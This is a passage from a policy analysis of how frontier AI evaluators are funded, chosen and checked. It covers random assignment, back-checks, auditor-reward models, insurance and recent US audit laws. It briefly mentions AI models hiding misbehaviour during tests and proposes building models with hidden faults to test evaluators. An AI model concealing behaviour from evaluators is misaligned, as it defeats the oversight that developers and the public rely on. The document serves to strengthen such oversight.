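A developer could reply that it doesn't rely on tests alone. Records of real use may reveal misbehaviour that a model hides during a test, but only if monitors recognise it. A model that isn't capable of causing a catastrophe may be safe enough even if its alignment is uncertain, but this argument becomes less useful as models become more capable. If a developer says its assessment is only meant to catch obvious problems, its public report should claim no more than that.

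Comparing evaluators with different funders on the same evidence can reveal a funder's influence, but detecting a weakness that all evaluators share requires knowing the right answer. Researchers could test for both by training some models to have a hidden fault and asking several evaluators to find it. If evaluators paid by developers and evaluators paid by charities each found 20% of the faults, the tests would be weak but there would be no sign of funder influence. If the developer-funded evaluators found 10% and the charity-funded evaluators found 30%, the difference might come from funding or from the charity-funded group's greater skill.

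### An experiment with randomly assigned sponsors

Random assignment would balance differences in skill between groups, on average. Researchers could collect 100 transcripts of AI models attempting hazardous tasks and recruit 120 qualified people to score each transcript from 0 to 100 for danger. A random half of the scorers would work for an AI developer that could hire them for a second round, and the rest would work for a charity on the same terms. Both groups would get the same fee, instructions and transcripts.

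The scorers would know their sponsor, but not which company made the model in each transcript or what scores other people gave. The researchers analysing the results wouldn't know which sponsor each group had until they had finished. If the developer's group gave lower scores on average, the sponsor would probably be the cause, because random assignment would have made the two groups similar in other ways.

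If each group had 60 people, and people's average scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points. If each transcript took 15 minutes to score, scoring would take 3,000 hours. At $100 an hour, that would cost $300,000, plus the cost of running the study.

The transcripts should include some clear successes and failures as well as ambiguous cases. Bias is likely to be larger in the ambiguous cases, and researchers could use the clear ones to check whether scorers misread even easy evidence. If both groups missed the same successes, they would share a weakness that researchers could not find just by comparing the groups with each other.

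Scorers could also write a short conclusion for the public, and other people could rate it without knowing the sponsor. In medical research, conclusions agreed with results less often in company-funded studies, so sponsorship might affect the conclusions even if the scores were the same.

The scorers would need a real chance of more work. If the researchers only put a company's logo on the instructions, they would be testing whether scorers like the company. The developer and the charity could each see their own scorers' results after the first round and choose ten of them for a well-paid second round. The researchers would need to explain these rules beforehand, and some scorers would probably guess the purpose of the study and take extra care to be fair.

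The experiment would test only how evaluators score existing evidence. It wouldn't measure how hard they search for dangerous behaviour, or reproduce the developer's power to give or withdraw access to its next model. Researchers could study search effort by giving each scorer a model and a fixed number of hours to find its best performance on a hazardous task. This would cost more, but it would test the kind of leniency that is easiest to excuse as a lack of time.

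## Changing who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under developer-pays, the usual arrangement for commissioned evaluations, the developer provides the money, selects the evaluator, and judges whether its report was accurate. Different people could do each of these.

Changing who pays achieves little if the developer still chooses the evaluator. In an earlier example, a favourable report was worth an extra $1.2 million to an evaluator because it made future work from the developer more likely. The report would be worth just as much if an industry fund paid but the developer still chose the evaluator. If the evaluator were instead drawn by lot from a list of four, each would have a 25% chance of getting the work whatever it had reported, so a favourable report would bring no extra work even if the developer paid the whole bill.

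When someone else checks an evaluator's report for accuracy, a slanted report is more likely to be discovered, which gives the evaluator less reason to slant it.

| Arrangement | Who funds | Who selects | Who judges accuracy | Main change in the evaluator's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-pays | Developer | Developer | Mostly nobody | None |
| Industry levy | Developers jointly | A fund, or still the developer | Possibly the fund | No single client controls the fee |
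| Regulator-run pool | Developers or taxpayers | Regulator | Regulator | The evaluator wants to please the regulator |
| Random assignment | Anyone | Chance | Needs a separate check | The report can't affect the next assignment |
| Insurer payment | Insurer, out of premiums | Insurer | Insurer, through its losses | The client loses money if a report is too reassuring |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | Government | Government or legislature | No fees, but the need for access remains |
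| Licensed private verifiers | Usually the developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Licensing body | A bad record can cost the verifier its licence |

### Pooling the money

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which AI companies might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated in 2025 that this would come to about $10 million to $50 million for each top company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate those who had worked with one company for a set period. Companies would face sanctions for retaliating against an assessor that reported interference.

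An evaluator paid this way would need to please the fund instead of the developer it was testing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, bring the founding members together and provide the first money. Developers share an interest in mild evaluations, so a fund that relied on their goodwill might come to prefer mild evaluators. If four companies contributed equal amounts voluntarily, any one of them could threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget. A compulsory levy would remove this threat.

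A regulator could collect the levy and choose the evaluators itself. This would work well if the regulator cared most about getting accurate reports. But a regulator that had already told the public a model was safe might not welcome a contrary finding, and evaluators would soon notice this and might soften their reports to keep being chosen.

### Adapting the Gujarat design

The new arrangement in the Gujarat pollution trial removed around 80% of the false passes. A version for frontier AI could work as follows.

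1. A law or binding agreement requires each developer to tell the pool about a new model well before release, and to admit whichever evaluator the pool sends.
2. The pool keeps a list of qualified evaluators for each area of risk. It leaves out any that have a financial stake in the developer or a competitor, or whose team members are discussing a job with either.
3. The pool draws one evaluator at random from the rest of the list.
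4. The pool pays a fixed fee, high enough to cover a thorough test and the same whatever the result.
5. The evaluator gets a standard level of access for a standard period. It registers its plan in advance and gives the pool its report and the full transcripts of its tests.
6. A second team repeats a random fifth of the work without seeing the first team's results. The first team doesn't know beforehand which fifth this will be.
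7. The pool pays a bonus for accuracy over several reports, and stops using evaluators with persistently poor records.

Suppose the pool commissions 30 evaluations a year at $600,000 each, and back-checks add a fifth to the cost. The total would be $21.6 million, which one large company's contribution could cover under Koivula and Tlaie's formula. (The number of evaluations and their price are invented.)

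The first step is the hardest because a frontier developer without a legal duty to submit to an audit, which Gujarat's plants had, could turn away an evaluator it disliked. Even a limited right to object would weaken the lottery. If one of five evaluators is lenient and the developer knows which, the lenient one has a 20% chance of getting the job. This rises to 33% if the developer can reject two of the others on security grounds, and to 100% if it can reject all four. The pool's rules could allow one objection per evaluation and require a written reason.

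Random assignment also doesn't remove other rewards. A developer could still offer jobs to an evaluator's staff, or give the evaluator free computing power for its other research. The pool would need its own rules on these rewards.

### Back-checking a noisy test

The pool can make bias easier to distinguish from noise by having the second team regrade the same transcripts instead of testing the model on new tasks.

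For example, an evaluator might test a model on 500 hazardous tasks, and a second team might re-mark a random 100 of them. Two honest markers would disagree on eight of these, and each would give the lower mark about half the time. If the first evaluator also marks five of the 100 as failures when they were successes, it will on average give the lower mark in nine disagreements and the higher mark in four.

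The table shows the chance of detecting this shading if the pool accepts a 5% rate of false accusations. The alternative check runs 100 new tasks, with a true success rate of 60%.

| Reports checked | Re-marking 100 transcripts per report | Running 100 new tasks per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | About 24% |
| 6 | About 96% | About 74% |

Six reports are enough for a fairly reliable check, but if the pool commissioned 12 evaluations a year in one area of risk and shared them equally among four evaluators, each evaluator would need two years to complete six. A bonus based on a single report would mostly reward luck, so the pool would have to base bonuses on reports from a similar period.

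Re-marking can't reveal that the first team stopped looking for better prompts too early. To check this, the second team needs the model itself and as many days as the first team had. If the second team gets the model to do something the first team reported it couldn't, and can repeat the result, the first report was wrong. This doesn't prove bias, but the pool should send less work to a team that often misses abilities others find, because that team is either lenient or not very good.

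The pool could also give evaluators a model whose abilities it already knows and present it as an ordinary assignment. This would be the most direct test of their accuracy, though they might recognise the model.

### When there are few evaluators

With only four qualified evaluators, some will soon end up checking each other's work. If evaluator A checks B and A's own checker is then picked at random from the other three, there is a one-in-three chance that it will be B, so both may decide to be lenient. In Gujarat, engineering colleges did the back-checks, which avoided this problem. Universities could do much of the re-marking for AI, because it takes less skill than designing the tests.

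Some fields may have only one qualified evaluator, for instance when tests involve classified information about weapons. A lottery would then be pointless, and the main protection would be a back-check by government scientists. To judge auditors' accuracy more generally, Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

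A central body could also increase the number of qualified evaluators. New evaluators can't easily get experience while developers prefer the few organisations they already know. The body could assign a new evaluator part of an evaluation, supervised by an experienced team.

### Why paying for discoveries fails

*Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory to show why paying auditors when they catch a company behaving unsafely can fail to reward good auditing. Its model has 50 auditors, 50 AI companies and a government that sets the auditors' rewards but can't tell which auditors are good.

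Each auditor first decides whether to invest in high-quality tests. A careful auditor invests and, in the main example, catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax auditor doesn't invest and catches none. Before any reward, the careful auditor has a loss of 1 unit and the lax one breaks even.

In this model, two companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. Each sees how good its auditor is, then chooses whether to take safety precautions. In the main example, a company that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60% risk of disaster. If an auditor catches the company, it must slow to half the safe speed. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only if their auditor is careful. With these numbers, the companies would do better as a group if they were all safe, but under lax auditors they end up unsafe.

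Bova and his coauthors compare two rewards for auditors, each worth 1.2 units. The government pays the first, a bounty, to auditors who catch an unsafe company. It pays the second, a "vigilant" reward, to every auditor but takes it back from those who miss an unsafe company. The table gives the auditor's net payoff.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant reward, careful auditor | Vigilant reward, lax auditor |
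|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row explains the result. When companies adjust to their auditor, a careful auditor prevents unsafe behaviour, so it has nothing to catch and loses 1 unit under the bounty. A larger bounty doesn't help, because the auditor can't earn it when companies behave well. In the long run no auditor invests, and companies go back to being unsafe. Mixing bounties with vigilant rewards only weakened the good effect of the vigilant rewards.

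Under the vigilant reward, the careful auditor earns 0.2 in the last row and the lax one earns nothing. If lax auditors never catch anyone, the reward only has to be larger than the extra cost of being careful, which is 1 unit here. In general, it has to satisfy

g > (extra cost of being careful) / (1 − p²)

where g is the reward and p is the lax auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If p were 50%, the reward would have to be above 1.33 units, because lax auditors would sometimes keep it.

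The vigilant reward doesn't work perfectly even in the model. If companies become safe whatever the auditor does, the first row applies, and a lax auditor earns more than a careful one. Auditors then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. Overly generous rewards or overly good tests can also slow companies down when risks are low enough that society would prefer them to go faster. Bova and colleagues still found that rewarding auditors balanced these dangers better than having the government regulate companies directly.

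In the model, the government always finds out when an auditor misses an unsafe company, which is a strong assumption for frontier AI. If it finds out only with probability d, a lax auditor in the last row loses the reward g only with that probability, so being careful is worthwhile only if d × g is more than 1. If the government discovers one miss in ten, the reward has to exceed 10 units, ten times the extra cost of being careful. Back-checks could raise d considerably. Giving auditors AI models with known faults would help even when every company was behaving well, because lax auditors would still have something to miss.

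The benefits also weakened when the number of AI companies in the model fell from 50 to 10, and there are fewer than 10 frontier developers in reality. Auditors in the model never hide what they find, so it covers only whether they work hard enough. Stopping captured auditors from keeping quiet about problems they find would require a different remedy.

### Making insurers pay

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that relied on a lenient evaluator would charge too little for coverage and have to pay the claims when something went wrong. It would therefore want an accurate report and have reason to rehire a strict evaluator.

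Insurance and inspection have been combined before. Koivula and Tlaie describe how, after a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products such as cars and medical devices. But boilers were common and exploded one at a time, so an insurer could learn from its losses and survive them. An insurer may be unable to do either with AI catastrophes.

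Catastrophic losses may be too rare for insurers to price. Suppose an insurer covers ten developers for ten years and pays no major claims. This would happen about 90% of the time if each developer had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and 37% of the time if the chance were 1%. For a policy that pays out $1 billion, the fair premium is $1 million a year in the first case and $10 million in the second, and the insurer's own record barely helps it choose between them. It would have to rely on the judgement of the evaluators it was supposed to discipline.

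The largest losses would also exceed what any insurer could pay. Suppose a safety measure costing $20 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would save society an average of $500 million a year. But an insurer with a $2 billion policy limit would save only $2 million a year, so it wouldn't ask the developer to pay for the measure. It would have similarly little reason to look for the danger. Insurance therefore gives better incentives for moderate harms, such as a costly cyberattack on one company, than for catastrophes.

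Insurers also compete for clients. If five insurers estimate the same developer's risk with independent errors, the most optimistic will usually offer the lowest premium and win the business. Unlike a rating agency, that insurer will lose money if it is wrong, but if losses are rare, it could collect premiums for many years before that happens. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's sales may accept that risk, and may not want an evaluator that drives clients away.

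Insurance can only discipline developers who would have to pay for the harm they cause. Koivula and Tlaie say this requires robust liability laws, since AI risks are more systemic and global than those in industries such as cars. Insurers may also prefer to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle insurers' requests for such exclusions quickly, and to insist on explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier developers.

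### Relying on public institutes

A publicly funded institute doesn't need developers' fees, and it can work with classified information. Thurnherr and colleagues list independence and information security among the advantages of having such institutes develop evaluations. They also cite a review of nine auditing regimes in which public bodies, or private bodies they appointed, tended to be more involved where risks were high and information was sensitive.

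Public funding replaces the influence of developers with that of politicians. A minister who hopes an AI company will build data centres in the country may not want a harsh report just before the deal is announced, and may control the institute's budget and who becomes its director. A government that wants stricter laws might prefer alarming findings. A budget fixed for several years and a legal right to publish without a minister's approval would reduce both kinds of pressure.

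Public institutes also have trouble hiring experts, because most people who can test frontier models could earn far more at a developer than public pay scales allow. Thurnherr and colleagues note that agencies can bring in private specialists for joint work, though this requires more coordination. But the specialists may also work for developers, which would bring back the conflict of interest that public funding was meant to remove. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that doing everything in public institutes is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators develop.

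An institute that needs a developer's permission to test unreleased models still has to stay on good terms with the developer. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues address a related problem in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) by distinguishing authority over an evaluation's design from authority over its infrastructure, such as computing, data, funding and model access. In 12 evaluation projects in Africa, teams that controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

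Adan and colleagues found a similar division among public institutes. In three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute moved from annotating data to designing tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues mostly looked at released models and differences between countries, so their results don't measure developers' influence, but the results support the broader point that an evaluator with money and good ideas still depends on whoever controls the machines. Only a legal right of access would change this for frontier models.

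### Licensing private verifiers

Several American proposals would have governments license private verifiers, which would compete for developers' business. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Supporters say private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators and can update their standards faster. AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifiers.

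A licence gives a verifier more to lose, but the threat of revoking it has to be believable. If a law required every large developer to hire a licensed verifier and only three existed, revoking one licence would leave a third of the market without a verifier, so the regulator might issue a warning instead.

The legal benefits of a certificate also affect which verifier a developer prefers. An early version of California's SB 813 would have told courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. This would have made a clean certificate much more valuable to developers, and a lenient verifier more attractive. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court without protecting them entirely, according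 to AI Frontiers.

### What the law requires

Three recent American state laws and one federal bill set rules for auditors of AI developers.

| Measure | Status | Who chooses the auditor | Rule on payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| California SB 813 | Law; state must set criteria by 2028 | Developer, if it wants an audit | Market rates, never conditional on the result |
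| California AB 1405 | Law; registration required from 2029 | Left to the parties | Reasonable fees don't count as a conflict of interest |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill introduced in July 2026 | Developer, from licensed verifiers for the largest companies | Developer may pay |

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have frontier AI safety laws, and only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must have an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the law,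 but can restrict copying and note-taking. The public gets a "high-level summary" within 30 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

These rules ban a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year. Unlike most evaluations discussed so far, the audit covers whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor could probably complete it without testing what a model can do.

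California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires these organisations to be free from the assessed company's control and to report funding changes that affect their independence. But the law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one.

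AB 1405 has more detailed rules about auditors' employment ties to the company. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers, which assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An individual may not seek or negotiate a job with the company while taking part in its audit (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor also may not assign anyone to the audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Accountants and accounting firms can follow their own profession's standards instead.

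The ban on job talks would address the kind of conflict that Bak-Coleman found in METR's assessment of Anthropic, but that assessment probably wouldn't count as a covered audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 also barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version dropped this rule, so an auditor can start discussing a job with the company right after finishing the report.

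Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act specifies when developers need independent assessments. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. The White House Accord, which OpenAI linked to its embedded assessments, is also voluntary, so it can't force developers to accept an evaluator they don't want.

The FRONTIER Act would go furthest. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as introduced on 23 July and pending in committee. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier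 for continuing assessment.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it found an imminent risk of catastrophe. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The bill would also override closely related state laws, including the Illinois law.

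Its rule for revoking licences resembles the vigilant reward in Bova and colleagues' model. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence only if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. A verifier would therefore have a strong reason to look for problems and put them in writing. However, it might protect itself by recommending every fix it could think of. The government would also still have to discover the failures.

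None of these American measures takes the choice of auditor away from the developer. The FRONTIER Act would need only a small change to do so, because it already creates a list of licensed verifiers and a federal official to oversee them. That official could assign each company a verifier at random, and the company would still pay.
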